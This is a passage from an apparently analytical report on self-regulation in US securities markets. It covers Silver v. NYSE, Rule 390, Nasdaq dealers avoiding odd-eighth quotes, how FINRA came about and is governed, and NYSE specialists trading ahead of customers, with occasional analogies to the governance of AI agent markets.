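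In February 1959 the New York Stock Exchange withdrew its approval without warning Silver, told its members to disconnect their lines to his firms, and ended his ticker service. Silver telephoned, wrote and travelled to New York to ask why, but officials repeatedly told him that the exchange didn't disclose its reasons. He said that one firm soon stopped operating as a result and that the other shrank badly. He sued in April 1959 and died before the case reached the Supreme Court, which decided *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) in his firms' favour.

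The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids competitors from jointly refusing to deal with another business. The exchange's members had done this, so they had broken the law unless something else justified the refusal. The exchange pointed to the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which required it to regulate its members. The Court agreed that this duty covered rules about whom members dealt with, because a dishonest or poorly funded dealer could harm a member's customers. But Congress had not exempted exchanges from antitrust law. The Court would assume an exemption only where the 1934 Act couldn't work without one, and only to the smallest extent necessary.

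A gap in public supervision helped decide the case. The SEC could order an exchange to change some of its rules, but it had no power to review how the exchange applied a rule to a particular person. Without antitrust law, nobody could have checked whether the exchange was protecting investors or merely injuring a competitor. The U.S. Supreme Court said the case might have been different if the SEC could have reviewed such decisions.

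The Court required the exchange to tell an outsider who protested why it was invoking the rule, and to give him a chance to answer. The exchange had done neither, so the Court held it liable without asking whether its reasons, most of which it disclosed during the lawsuit, were good. The exchange had little basis for claiming that hearings were impractical, since its constitution already guaranteed notice and a hearing to members accused of breaking its rules. Silver had no such protection because he wasn't a member, although the exchange's decision hurt him far more than it hurt the members who lost a telephone line.

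Justice Stewart, joined by Justice Harlan, thought this went too far. As Stewart read the ruling, a bucket-shop operator who was swindling the public could collect three times his losses if the exchange cut him off without a hearing, and the exchange couldn't defend itself by proving the fraud. He would have protected anything an exchange did in good faith to carry out its duty to regulate. His example is troubling, but a good-faith test would be hard to apply to an enforcer that keeps its reasons secret and competes with the people it excludes. The exchange's members did over half of the country's over-the-counter business by value, and trading in over-the-counter stocks brought in about a fifth of their gross income. That doesn't prove that they wanted to remove Silver as a competitor, and the Court didn't find that they did.

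The decision may protect outsiders less well against a platform owned by one company. The Court treated the disconnection of the telephone lines as a boycott because many competing firms had acted together through the exchange. It didn't rule on the ticker service, which came directly from the exchange floor. The trial judge had left that claim for trial, partly because it was unclear whether the exchange had acted for its members together or by itself. If a company that runs an agent market decides by itself to ban an agent, the case looks more like the ticker claim than the telephone claim.

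### Fixed commissions and the ban on trading elsewhere

Until May 1975, members of the New York Stock Exchange charged fixed minimum commissions, so customers couldn't find a cheaper broker among them. The exchange's Rule 394 helped protect those commissions by restricting members from trading listed shares elsewhere. For example, a pension fund selling 10,000 shares at a fixed commission of 30 cents a share would pay $3,000, while a dealer outside the exchange, free to set his own price, might handle the sale for $1,000. If members could send him the order, customers would soon ask them to, and the fixed commission would be hard to maintain.

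The fund could still go directly to the outside dealer, because the exchange's rules bound neither of them. But few members could risk expulsion for breaking those rules. In 1962 the exchange handled 86% of the dollar volume on all registered American exchanges.

The ban on trading elsewhere outlived fixed commissions by 25 years. In 1976 the exchange replaced Rule 394 with Rule 390, which barred members and their affiliates from trading any listed stock over the counter, for themselves or for customers. The exchange argued that the ban got investors better prices, and the argument has some force. Suppose the highest price any buyer offers for a share is $20.00 and the lowest any seller will accept is $20.10. A broker with one customer's order to sell and another's to buy can buy the share himself at $20.00, resell it at $20.10 and keep the 10 cents. On the exchange floor, the two orders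 might meet at $20.05, and each customer would be 5 cents better off. In the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2000), the exchange described the broker's profit as almost riskless and warned that such dealing kept "captive" customers' orders away from other buyers and sellers.

This defence also suggests that the rule did not protect every member's income. Large brokerage firms were members too, and the rule stopped them from making that profit on many stocks. It probably did more for members who earned their living on the floor, such as the specialists, each of whom was the exchange's only market maker in his assigned stocks. In 1998, specialists were the buyer or the seller in about a quarter of the exchange's share volume.

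The SEC (2000) accepted the exchange's aim but not its method. Electronic trading networks could also match customers' orders without a dealer, but the rule barred members from trading the stocks it covered for their own account on these networks. The rule's exception for foreign markets also gave members a reason to send orders abroad after the exchange closed, and neither the exchange nor the SEC could watch the trading there.

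The SEC didn't claim that Rule 390 had caused poor service on the exchange, and it cited studies with favorable findings about the exchange's prices. In one, the exchange's price for sellers matched the best available anywhere about 97% of the time. More than half of small orders in stocks with a wide gap between buying and selling prices got a better price than the best one publicly displayed. But Rule 390 applied to many of the exchange's busiest stocks at the time, so these results can't show how the exchange would have performed without it.

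The stocks that Rule 390 didn't cover are more informative. From 1980 the SEC exempted every stock listed after 26 April 1979. In September 1999 the exchange handled 83.9% of all trading in its listed stocks, and by October the stocks still covered by the rule made up 46% of its volume. Even if all the trading elsewhere was in exempt stocks, the exchange would have handled about 74% of the trading in those stocks. Most of that trading evidently came to the exchange without the rule, which makes it hard to argue that good prices depended on the ban. But electronic rivals were only beginning to enter this market, so the exchange couldn't count on keeping that share.

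The regulator was slow to remove the rule. Congress told the SEC in 1975 to review such restrictions, and the SEC began proceedings that September, but for more than two decades it only narrowed them. In October 1999 its chairman, Arthur Levitt, criticised Rule 390 before Congress. The exchange applied to repeal the rule six weeks later, and the SEC approved the repeal on 5 May 2000. None of the twelve parties who commented wanted to keep the rule, though four thought the SEC should first deal with the danger of splitting trade among too many markets.

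The exchange shared that worry and asked the SEC for a new rule requiring any broker that traded against its own customer's order to offer a better price than the best one publicly displayed. In its statement on the day of the repeal, the New York Stock Exchange (2000) called for an industry-wide reform that would cover every stock. Rule 390 had bound only members and their affiliates, but the proposed rule would bind all brokers and dealers. The National Association of Securities Dealers, a self-regulatory body whose members traded over the counter, objected that the exchange's specialists could match the best displayed price while competing dealers would have to beat it.

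## The American brokerage regulator, from NASD to FINRA

The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) had a conflict of interest in the 1990s because it regulated the brokers and dealers who traded outside the exchanges and also owned Nasdaq, then the country's second-largest stock market. For several years it did little while Nasdaq's dealers kept their customers' trading costs artificially high. In 1996, while the SEC was investigating it, the NASD split its regulatory work from its market business. The SEC censured it that August, and in 2007 the NASD became the core of FINRA.

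### Why Congress relied on private enforcers

The New York Stock Exchange disciplined its own members for over a century before Congress regulated it, but this didn't prevent the abuses of the 1920s, when groups of traders bought a stock together, leaked false information to push up the price, and then sold. Joseph Kennedy made more than $60,000 in four months from one such pool, as Irwin, Lane and colleagues recount in *Self-Regulation of the American Retail Securities Markets* (2012). State regulators had little power over a national exchange.

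The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC, with Kennedy as its first chairman, but let the exchanges keep regulating their members under SEC supervision. William O. Douglas, a later chairman, compared the government's role to a loaded, well-oiled shotgun behind the door that he hoped nobody would ever have to use. Van Koten and Ortmann's model depends on a similar threat.

Dealers who traded over the counter belonged to no exchange. The industry had drafted a code of conduct for them, which President Roosevelt made binding in 1934, but the Supreme Court soon struck down the law behind it. The Maloney Act of 1938 filled the gap by letting associations of brokers register with the SEC and regulate their own members. The NASD registered the following year. According to *The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (Peirce, 2015), no other association of over-the-counter dealers registered.

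Brokers could at first stay out of the NASD. From 1964 Congress allowed the SEC to regulate those firms directly, and by 1983 it was supervising about 600 of them. The SEC then concluded that this was an inefficient use of its resources, and Congress abolished the programme and made NASD membership compulsory. A broker who disliked the NASD's rules could no longer resign and stay in business. It is unusual for a public supervisor to do this job itself and then hand it over to a private one, but the SEC's reasons were mostly about cost, so the episode is weak evidence about which of the two policed brokers better.

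Until 1975 the SEC could do little to a negligent self-regulator except cancel its registration or change its rules, and it rarely did either. In 1966 it moved to close the San Francisco Mining Exchange, but closing the NASD, the only association of over-the-counter dealers, would have left nobody to regulate them. Amendments to the Securities Exchange Act in 1975 gave the SEC milder penalties and required self-regulators to get its approval for every new rule.

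In rough outline, FINRA today files proposed rules with the SEC, which publishes them for comment and then approves or rejects them. The SEC can also change existing rules itself. If a FINRA examiner finds that a broker has been cheating customers, FINRA can bring a case before a panel of one professional hearing officer and two people from the industry. The broker can appeal to a FINRA council with equal numbers of public and industry members, and FINRA's board may then take up the case. The SEC can uphold the penalty, change it or send the case back, and the broker can then appeal to the federal courts.

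FINRA does most of this work without the SEC. In 2012 it carried out more than 1,800 routine examinations of firms and another 5,100 prompted by a tip or a particular concern. It brought 1,535 disciplinary actions in 2013. Peirce points out that the SEC reviews only a few of these cases because most end in a settlement. She also notes that SEC staff usually approve FINRA's rules under authority delegated by the commissioners.

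### The missing eighths on Nasdaq

In the early 1990s most American share prices moved in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. An average of eleven dealers competed in each Nasdaq stock, and each displayed a price at which it would buy and a higher one at which it would sell. The gap between the highest buying price and the lowest selling price, called the inside spread, was a cost to investors and income for dealers.

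Suppose the most any dealer offers for a share is $20 and the least any dealer charges is $20¼. An investor who buys 1,000 shares and immediately sells them pays $20,250, gets back $20,000 and loses $250. If one dealer cuts its selling price to $20⅛, the loss falls to $125. But if every dealer avoids the odd eighths (⅛, ⅜, ⅝ and ⅞), the next price below $20¼ is $20, which is what dealers are paying for the share. No dealer wants to sell at that price, so the spread between the two prices stays at 25 cents.

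Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, examined 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks and found that dealers almost never quoted 70 of them, including Apple, in odd eighths. Differences in trading activity and other factors that usually affect spreads couldn't explain the pattern. They raised the possibility that the dealers were colluding without an explicit agreement.

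National newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) reports that on the 27th, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths, and average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. The same happened in Apple on the next trading day. In Apple and Microsoft, virtually all the dealers in the study changed their quotes together.

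Publicity may not have been the only cause. On 24 May, two days before the first newspaper reports, a senior NASD executive had met dealers at the investment bank Bear Stearns and urged them to narrow their spreads. The change was also much slower in less famous stocks. Before May 1994, dealers routinely used all the eighths in about 12% of Nasdaq's larger-company stocks priced above $10. By July 1995, about 22% of these stocks had the narrower spreads traditionally associated with that practice. Still, dealers' costs can't have halved overnight, so the old spreads in the best-known stocks were evidently wider than they needed to be.

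Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, offered an explanation that did not require the dealers to have colluded. It was based on preference trading, in which brokers send orders to a favoured dealer whether or not it is quoting the best price, and the dealer fills them itself at the best price on the screen. A dealer that improves its quote therefore wins few extra orders and earns less on those it would have received anyway, so each dealer might decide independently not to improve its quote.

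In *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, Barclay (1997) studied stocks that moved from Nasdaq to an exchange. Spreads fell immediately in stocks whose dealers had avoided odd eighths, but not in the others. This is evidence that the Nasdaq spreads were too wide, but it doesn't show why, since a move to an exchange also changes how brokers handle orders. Barclay disclosed that he was consulting for the investors suing the dealers.

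Economists could go only so far with price data. The SEC had the power to demand more, and it subpoenaed thousands of hours of recordings from dealers' telephone lines and questioned traders under oath. In its report of August 1996, the SEC described an unwritten convention that senior traders taught to junior ones. A dealer whose own buying and selling prices were at least 75 cents apart was supposed to use only even eighths. (A single dealer's gap was usually wider than the inside spread, because the best buying price and the best selling price tended to come from different dealers.)

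Traders who broke the convention got angry or mocking phone calls from other dealers, some of whom refused to trade with them. One trader testified that when he was young, the calls had stopped him from narrowing spreads because he wanted to be accepted. This testimony is harder to reconcile with Godek's explanation, because nobody would have needed to make the calls if no dealer had any reason to improve its quotes.

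The SEC also relied on evidence from Instinet, a private system where dealers and large investors could trade at prices the public couldn't see. On Instinet, the same dealers used odd and even eighths almost equally in the same stocks, and about 85% of the prices they offered were better than the best price on Nasdaq. By itself, this doesn't establish whether they colluded. A dealer on Instinet could offer one trader a better price without having to give it to all its ordinary customers, which would be attractive with or without collusion.

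The Justice Department found no sign that the dealers had ever met and made an explicit agreement. The SEC thought this didn't matter much, since a custom that traders enforce by harassment can cost investors as much as an explicit agreement.

### What the NASD knew

The NASD had heard about the convention four years before the newspapers did. In August 1989 the New York Stock Exchange wrote to a company listed on Nasdaq, claiming to offer narrower spreads and inviting the company to move. The NASD's Trading Committee discussed the letter in June 1990. One member explained that dealers had an "ethic" against narrowing spreads, and two others said that anyone who tried it would get telephone calls. The committee decided that the ethic was a matter for a dealers' trade association, and the NASD opened no investigation.

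In a 1992 memorandum to management, a senior NASD executive described the missing odd eighths and the pressure on dealers who narrowed spreads, and recommended protecting those dealers from harassment. Management again did not investigate. When *Forbes* reported the complaining telephone calls in 1993, the same executive told his colleagues, "I believe this to be true." After Christie and Schultz's study appeared, the NASD issued denials and paid for research to discredit it. Its agreement for one economic study it sponsored let it block publication by paying $1,000.

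The NASD cared about wide spreads, which could drive listed companies away from Nasdaq. But it treated them as a commercial problem and tried to solve it without accusing its members of anything. One of its remedies, the excess spread rule, may have made the problem worse. The rule limited each dealer's spread to 125% of the average of the three narrowest in the stock. If the three narrowest spreads were all 75 cents, the limit was about 94 cents. If those three dealers narrowed their spreads to 50 cents, the limit fell to 62.5 cents, and every dealer still at 75 cents had to narrow too. This gave dealers a new reason to complain when a competitor improved its prices.

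The dealers had great influence over the NASD. They held a majority on the committees that ran Nasdaq and drafted its trading rules. An outside review led by former senator Warren Rudman described the Trading Committee as "quite literally, a traders' committee, and more importantly, a dealers' committee." Local committees of member firms decided which disciplinary cases to bring, judged them, and approved or refused new members.

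The NASD did enforce rules vigorously when its dealers wanted it to. Nasdaq's Small Order Execution System automatically executed small orders, obliging dealers to trade at the prices they displayed. Dealers disliked the brokers who used it very actively. The NASD listed a special telephone number for reporting these brokers' violations, conducted sweeping examinations of some of them, and delayed applications from firms that looked likely to trade the same way. The SEC took no position on whether the brokers had broken the rules, and some may have.

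Dealers had a corresponding duty to honour the prices they displayed, but the NASD enforced it much less. From 1991 to 1994 it brought six such formal cases against firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, a group that included the larger firms. It brought 13 in 1995, after learning that the SEC was concerned. Dealers also had to report each trade within 90 seconds so that everyone could see the latest prices. They reported at least 3.6% of Nasdaq trades late between February and December 1994, compared with 0.09% on the New York Stock Exchange. According to the SEC, some traders admitted delaying reports deliberately.

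The NASD's leniency towards dealers fits DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty's model of self-regulation, but the model doesn't account for the NASD's eager pursuit of brokers whom dealers disliked. An enforcer that serves one group of members may be too lenient with that group and too harsh with others, and this won't be visible in the total number of cases.

The SEC (1996) censured the NASD, which settled without admitting or denying the findings. The NASD committed to spending $100m over five years on surveillance and enforcement instead of paying a fine. It also had to record every order in detail, protect its staff from members' commercial interests, and put professional hearing officers in charge of disciplinary hearings. The committees lost their power to stop cases from being brought.

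The NASD had already moved regulation and the Nasdaq market into separate subsidiaries that year. In 2000 its members voted to turn Nasdaq into an independent, for-profit company. In January 1997, Nasdaq also began phasing in new SEC rules on how dealers handled orders. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) consider the most important change to be the one that added the prices dealers offered on systems such as Instinet to Nasdaq's public display. This made it harder for a dealer to offer other professionals a better price while hiding it from the public.

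Public oversight worked in this case, but late. The SEC supervised the NASD throughout, but opened its formal inquiry only in the autumn of 1994, after the study, the lawsuits and the newspaper stories. It acknowledged in its report that it shared responsibility for preventing what had happened. Two economists outside the industry found the missing eighths in price data, which suggests that publishing detailed trading records may be as useful for policing a market as giving anyone new powers. But it took a subpoena to learn what the dealers were saying to one another.

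### How FINRA came about

By the early 2000s about 180 large firms belonged to both the NASD and the New York Stock Exchange, so two self-regulators examined them, sometimes under conflicting rules. The New York exchange was also about to become a for-profit company, which made it more awkward for the exchange to regulate its own customers. In 2004 the SEC set out seven possible reforms, including direct regulation by the SEC. The industry preferred a single self-regulator for all brokers, with each exchange still responsible for its own market. On 30 July 2007 the NASD merged with the part of the New York exchange that regulated member firms to form FINRA.

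FINRA is a large non-profit company. At the end of 2013 it regulated about 4,100 firms and 636,000 individuals, with about 3,400 employees and a budget of nearly $1bn. The SEC had about 4,000 employees and $1.3bn for all its work, which covered more than 25,000 firms. FINRA's chief executive earned about $2.25m a year, compared with $165,300 for the chairman of the SEC.

The industry pays for nearly all of this. The table shows FINRA's main sources of revenue in 2013, as Peirce reports them.

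| Source | Revenue in 2013 |
|---|---|
| Regulatory fees, including a charge on share sales | $414.6m |
| Registration, examination and review fees | $206.4m |
| Surveillance and other services under contract | $115.2m |
| Fines | $60.4m |
| Trade reporting services | $58.4m |
| Arbitration and mediation | $36.2m |

Fines made up about 7% of the total, and FINRA says it uses them for capital spending and regulatory projects, not day-to-day costs. This reduces but doesn't remove the temptation to fine firms to raise money. FINRA earns more when people trade more, but it would get the same fee from an honest sale as from a dishonest one. It has much less financial reason to tolerate misconduct than a platform that takes a commission on suspicious transfers.

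FINRA's board had 24 seats in 2014. Ten went to people from the industry, with some reserved for small, medium and large firms, because small and large firms had fought over control of the NASD. Thirteen went to "public governors", who can't have a material business relationship with a broker, and one went to the chief executive. Peirce argues that a body whose regulated firms hold a minority of seats isn't a self-regulator. Cook replies that little changed in 2007, because the NASD had already had a non-industry majority for at least ten years. The NASD did give up industry control of its board in 1996, while the SEC was investigating it.

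A single regulator can also monitor trading across markets. The New York Stock Exchange handled 79.1% of trading in its own listed shares in 2005 but only 25.1% four years later, so a trader could split a manipulation between that exchange and other markets. Exchanges began paying FINRA to monitor their trading, and by mid-2010 it covered about 80% of the American share market, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*. This partly solves the problem of the tenth platform. If ten agent markets hired the same regulator and were all willing to share their records, it could catch a transfer that began on one and ended on another.

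### How well it catches misconduct

FINRA regulated Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm but failed to detect his fraud, which had cost investors billions of dollars by the time he confessed in December 2008. FINRA contended that he had hidden the fraud in his investment advisory business, which was outside its authority, and in 2010 it began asking the SEC to let it regulate investment advisers too.

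That defence may be fair, but the fraud was within the SEC's reach and the SEC missed it too. Irwin and colleagues cite an official inquiry that found the SEC had enough information as early as 1992 to justify a thorough investigation. The case therefore supports closing gaps between enforcers, but it is a weak argument for preferring public enforcers to private ones.

Evidence on ordinary misconduct is more systematic. In *Reforming FINRA*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Burton (2017) quotes a study by the economists Egan, Matvos and Seru, who found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, as did more than 15% at some of the largest firms. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those found another job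 in the industry within a year.

Together, the last two figures mean that of every 100 advisers caught, about 50 keep their jobs and another 22 are back at work in the industry within a year. Most known offenders stay in business even though FINRA has a compulsory register of every broker in the country. This seems to be mainly a choice, since FINRA can bar people permanently.

Burton warns against reading too much into the figures. A high rate of recorded misconduct could mean that FINRA is strict, and many of the advisers who found new jobs may have done something minor. There is also no similar industry under a different enforcer for comparison.

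FINRA's economists have found that misconduct is fairly predictable. In a 2015 working paper, they ranked brokers by how likely each was to harm investors. The riskiest fifth accounted for more than 55% of the cases of harm. Predictions improved when the economists added information about whether a broker's colleagues had caused harm, some of it from records that FINRA doesn't publish. Investors who look up a broker on FINRA's public register therefore know less about the risk than FINRA does. But some of the unpublished records are complaints that nobody has upheld, and publishing those could harm innocent people.

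### Two opposite complaints

Lawyers who represent investors complain that FINRA is too close to the industry. *FINRA Governance Review*, a report by Stoltmann and Edwards for the lawyers' association, PIABA, examined the careers of FINRA's public governors and found that many had spent decades on Wall Street. The chairman at the time held a public seat while working as chief investment officer of the insurer Travelers and serving as a director of a bank that owned a FINRA member firm. He had served about 14 years on the boards of FINRA and the NASD, although FINRA's by-laws limit public governors to two consecutive three-year terms. The NASD had originally classed him as an industry governor and later reclassified him as a public one, although he was still in the same job.

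PIABA's members make their living bringing claims against brokers, so they may be inclined to see bias. Experience in the industry also helps a regulator understand it. But it is hard to defend counting a director of a regulated firm's owner as a representative of the public, and requiring a public majority achieves little if the regulator's board can decide who counts as public.

Conservative and libertarian critics complain that FINRA has the powers of a government agency without the usual restraints. Peirce, who later became an SEC commissioner, made this case at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. Burton lists some of the consequences. FINRA doesn't have to answer freedom-of-information requests, and its board meets in private. Courts have generally declined to treat it as part of the state when brokers claim a constitutional right to a fair procedure, but they give it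 the same immunity from private lawsuits as a government regulator, so brokers can't sue it for regulating them badly. They also can't vote out the majority of its board or leave FINRA.

An operator's terms of service can also give the operator wide discretion and users little right of appeal, but a user can refuse the contract and go elsewhere. Congress removed that option for brokers when it made membership compulsory. If a legislature required every owner of an AI agent to join one private body, the same objection would apply.

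Both complaints can be true, because a small brokerage firm may have no real influence over FINRA while former executives of large ones set its policy. Both sets of critics also think the SEC watches FINRA too loosely. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the SEC had done little or nothing to oversee FINRA's governance and executive pay. The SEC told the auditors that it checked whether the board had the right mix of members, but had not examined members' conflicts of interest. Cook stresses that the SEC can reject FINRA's rules, overturn its penalties and remove its directors. These are strong powers, and the SEC used similar ones against the NASD in 1996, but they restrain FINRA only if the SEC monitors it.

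In 2024, in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, the federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling Alpine, a brokerage firm in Utah, until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for requesting a review had run out. FINRA had accused the firm of disobeying an order to stop certain practices, and had begun a fast-track proceeding to expel it. The expulsion would have taken effect before any SEC review, and a firm that can't trade may not survive long enough to win an appeal. The court held that expelling the firm this way was probably unconstitutional, because a private body would be exercising government power without a government agency having the final say.

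The court let the proceeding itself continue and didn't decide whether FINRA's whole structure was constitutional. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025. The ruling didn't change most of FINRA's work, including fines and examinations. But it did affect quick expulsion, the penalty that would matter most against a firm whose agents were doing damage quickly. A platform that closes an account under its own contract isn't using power that Congress gave it, so it can still act at once. A body modeled on FINRA that AI companies were required to join might have to wait for a public agency before it could shut anyone out.

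## Exchanges that police their own customers for profit

Unlike FINRA, most large stock exchanges are now companies owned by shareholders, which makes them the closest supervised equivalent to the operator of an agent market. Brokers used to own the exchange where they traded, and each usually had one vote. Through a change called demutualization, ownership passed to investors who may never trade there, and the brokers became customers. The Stockholm exchange converted in the early 1990s, followed by London, Toronto and Hong Kong, among others. The New York Stock Exchange converted in 2006.

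Exchanges became shareholder-owned companies mainly for commercial reasons. GAO's *Securities Markets* (2002), a report by the audit office of Congress, explains that brokers who earned their living as intermediaries might be reluctant to approve technology that reduced their income, while shareholders would welcome it if it attracted business. A company could also raise money by selling shares.

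### What the profit motive adds

An exchange that charges for each trade earns more when volume rises. Investigators cost money, and a broker who dislikes being investigated may take its orders to a rival, so the exchange has a financial incentive to police its customers lightly. This incentive is strongest when an exchange depends on a few large firms. The SEC's *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation* (2004) gives the example of the National Stock Exchange, a small American exchange where one member paid 29% of all transaction charges in 2002 and 47% in 2003.

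Suppose an exchange like this collects $100m a year in transaction charges, and its largest member accounts for $47m of that. If a $1m fine raises the chance that this member leaves for a year by more than about two percentage points, the exchange can expect to lose money on it, even if it keeps the $1m. The same fine against a member worth $100,000 a year carries no such risk. Losing business to rivals adds to the pressure, because it leaves the exchange with less revenue to supervise the same number of members.

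An exchange can also be too strict with members that compete with it. By October 2001, private electronic trading networks handled over 30% of trading in Nasdaq stocks. Most were also members of the NASD, which still controlled Nasdaq. According to GAO, the NASD filed a rule to let Nasdaq charge higher fees to members that used its quotation system but reported less than 95% of their trades through it. The type of filing let the rule take effect immediately. One of the networks objected, and after discussions with the SEC, the NASD refiled the rule under a procedure that required public comment and SEC approval.

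In *Stock Exchanges at the Crossroads*, Fleckner (2006) considers the combination of profit-seeking and regulatory power the main danger of demutualization. He doubts that an exchange would neglect its market as a whole, since its reputation is its most valuable asset, but he expects it to be too soft on itself and too severe on competitors, perhaps unintentionally. The NASD had shown much the same bias in favor of dealers and against their rivals, even though it was a non-profit body.

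For the World Bank paper *Conflicts of interest in self-regulation*, Carson (2003) surveyed exchanges and regulators in Asia, Europe and North America. He concluded that demutualization brings new and greater conflicts, although the exchanges and regulators disagreed widely about them. Many countries were already reducing exchanges' role in regulation. The New York Stock Exchange, which had indefinitely postponed its own conversion to a for-profit company, told GAO that converting would create no new conflicts because its incentives would stay the same. SEC officials agreed that non-profit exchanges had conflicts too, but thought a for-profit exchange might pursue its commercial interests more aggressively, for example by spending regulatory fees on other parts of its business.

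A for-profit exchange can be taken over, a risk that hardly exists for a members' club. In August 2000 the company that owned the Stockholm exchange made a hostile bid for the London Stock Exchange (Bradley, 2001, *Demutualization of Financial Exchanges*). The London exchange fought it off, but the attempt showed that a buyer could gain control of an exchange and whatever regulatory powers it holds. That buyer might be a firm the exchange regulates. In November 2004 the SEC proposed to prevent this by limiting any broker's stake in an exchange to 20%. Unless the law sets a similar limit for agent markets, a company that owns thousands of agents could buy the operator that polices them.

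### Whether distrust costs an exchange more

According to the reputation argument, a shareholder-owned exchange that enforces its rules less should lose more from distrust than it saves. An SEC economist told GAO that nobody could predict which effect would be stronger. Keaveny expected competition between exchanges to give them more reason to police themselves. Mutual funds, large customers of the exchanges, told GAO that wider ownership might help them by weakening the brokers' influence.

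Reiffen and Robe's model, described earlier, makes this argument more precise. When brokers in the model differ from one another, some may cheat even though customers expect it, and a member-owned exchange is more likely than a for-profit one to tolerate the cheating. They also find that enforcement costs the for-profit exchange more, so an exchange must have some other reason to convert to for-profit ownership.

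The model concerns the kind of misconduct uncovered in 2003 at the New York Stock Exchange, where brokers with privileged positions on the trading floor had cheated the customers whose orders they handled. The scandal is a test of whether the fear of losing public trust makes an exchange enforce its rules. It can't show how the profit motive affects an exchange, because the New York Stock Exchange still belonged to its members at the time.

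### Trading ahead of customers in New York

Each stock on the New York Stock Exchange had one specialist, who ran the trading in it. Customers' orders reached him through an electronic system called DOT or through brokers on the floor. If one customer wanted to buy and another to sell, the specialist was supposed to match them. He could trade for his own firm's account only when reasonably necessary to keep the market fair and orderly, for example if there were sellers but no buyers.

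Some specialists instead bought from the seller and immediately resold to the buyer at a higher price, a practice the industry called interpositioning. The exchange had criticised brokers for doing much the same off the floor. On 1,000 shares, a 10-cent gap between the two prices earned the specialist's firm $100 at no risk and left the buyer and the seller each $50 worse off than if their orders had been matched at the midpoint.

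A specialist could also trade ahead of a customer. Suppose the specialist's firm and a customer both want to sell 1,000 shares, and a buyer is offering $30.00. The specialist sells his firm's shares first. By the time he handles the customer's order, the price is $29.90, so the customer receives $29,900 instead of $30,000. Sometimes the market moved away from a customer's minimum or maximum price, and the order never went through.

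In March 2004 five specialist firms agreed to pay $241.8m for trades of this kind between 1999 and 2003, without admitting or denying the allegations. According to the SEC, $154.1m was disgorgement (repayment of improper profits) and $87.7m was penalties. Two more firms settled for $5.2m that July, so every specialist firm on the exchange had now paid.

The penalties were smaller than they look. If the disgorgement equalled the five firms' gains, they paid $1.57 for every dollar gained. A firm that foresaw those terms would still have expected to profit from cheating unless it put its chance of being caught above about 64%. This estimate ignores damage to the firm's reputation and the risk to staff, some of whom were charged individually.

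Injured customers received only part of the settlement money, though an SEC official had said they would be the ultimate beneficiaries of the payments. According to NYU's *LaBranche & Co. LLC*, an entry in a database of enforcement cases, $159.8m was still in the funds after six rounds of distributions, and the SEC ordered the remainder sent to the US Treasury. The $159.8m was nearly two-thirds of what the firms had paid in.

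### How the exchange missed it

The exchange's enforcement staff investigated the firms jointly with the SEC. But in April 2005 the SEC found that the exchange had failed to police its specialists for nearly four years, while they engaged in widespread unlawful trading for their firms' accounts. The SEC censured the exchange, which agreed to set aside $20m for an outside auditor of its regulatory work and to install audio and video surveillance. The SEC had also found in 1999 that the exchange failed to detect and stop unlawful trading by independent brokers on the same floor.

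The fear of losing public confidence evidently didn't prevent this misconduct. In 2002, while it was going on, the exchange's chairman assured GAO that the exchange would always have a strong economic reason to protect its reputation as a well-regulated market. SEC officials were no more alert to the problem, and told GAO that the self-regulatory structure was working adequately and needed no immediate change.

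Customers didn't leave in large numbers either. According to the SEC, the exchange still handled about 80% of trading in its listed stocks in September 2004, six months after the first settlements. Its share later fell steeply, but electronic rivals were growing quickly, so the fall is weak evidence that customers were belatedly punishing the exchange. A customer who loses $50 on a $30,000 trade has little chance of noticing. The reputation argument works only if somebody can see the harm, and here the specialists were best placed to see it.

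The exchange's rules did prohibit more than the law against fraud. In April 2005 the SEC charged 20 former specialists, alleging thousands of improper trades that had cost customers millions of dollars. The SEC later cleared some of them of fraud but found that their trading had broken the exchange's rules. This supports Cook's argument that a self-regulator can punish sharp practice that falls short of fraud. However, the exchange had not enforced its rules against all of these traders, and the SEC directed its staff to request an order requiring it to discipline the rest.

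### Who set Richard Grasso's pay

Richard Grasso was chairman and chief executive of the New York Stock Exchange through most of this period, so he was ultimately responsible for regulating the specialists. He lost the job in 2003 after a public outcry over his $188m pay package. A year earlier, GAO had reported that 12 of the exchange's 27 directors came from the securities industry. Firms that the exchange regulated therefore had a large say in its chief regulator's pay.

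The arrangement rewarded Grasso for the success of a business whose largest customers he also had to discipline. This doesn't show that anyone bought lenient treatment, and his supporters could point to the exchange's commercial success. Bradley quotes his 1999 testimony to a Senate committee, in which he rejected the idea that the exchange was "a quasi-public utility." New York's attorney general sued to recover part of the money, but the courts dismissed the case in 2008 and Grasso kept the money.

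The exchange changed its governance in December 2003, two years before it had shareholders. The new rules barred almost anyone connected with the exchange, its members or its listed companies from serving as an independent director. One committee of these directors set staff pay. Another reviewed the budget for regulation each year, and a new chief regulatory officer reported directly to it. The exchange also created an advisory board of 22 people from the firms and other groups that used it, so that its customers could still give their views. These changes needed the SEC's approval but no new statute, yet the exchange made them only after a scandal.

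### Helping a customer under investigation

In 2013 the SEC fined the Chicago Board Options Exchange for failures in its regulatory work, including poor enforcement of rules against abusive short selling, in which traders sell shares they don't own and then fail to deliver them. The exchange's staff had also helped a member firm prepare its written defence when the SEC investigated the firm over such trades.

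The exchange's staff may have thought they were looking after a customer, but a public supervisor would probably call it corruption if its own staff helped a suspect in this way. It is uncertain how much the profit motive contributed, because the exchange's enforcement had begun to deteriorate in 2008, two years before it converted to shareholder ownership. The misconduct came to light because the SEC was investigating the firm itself and didn't depend on the exchange for evidence.

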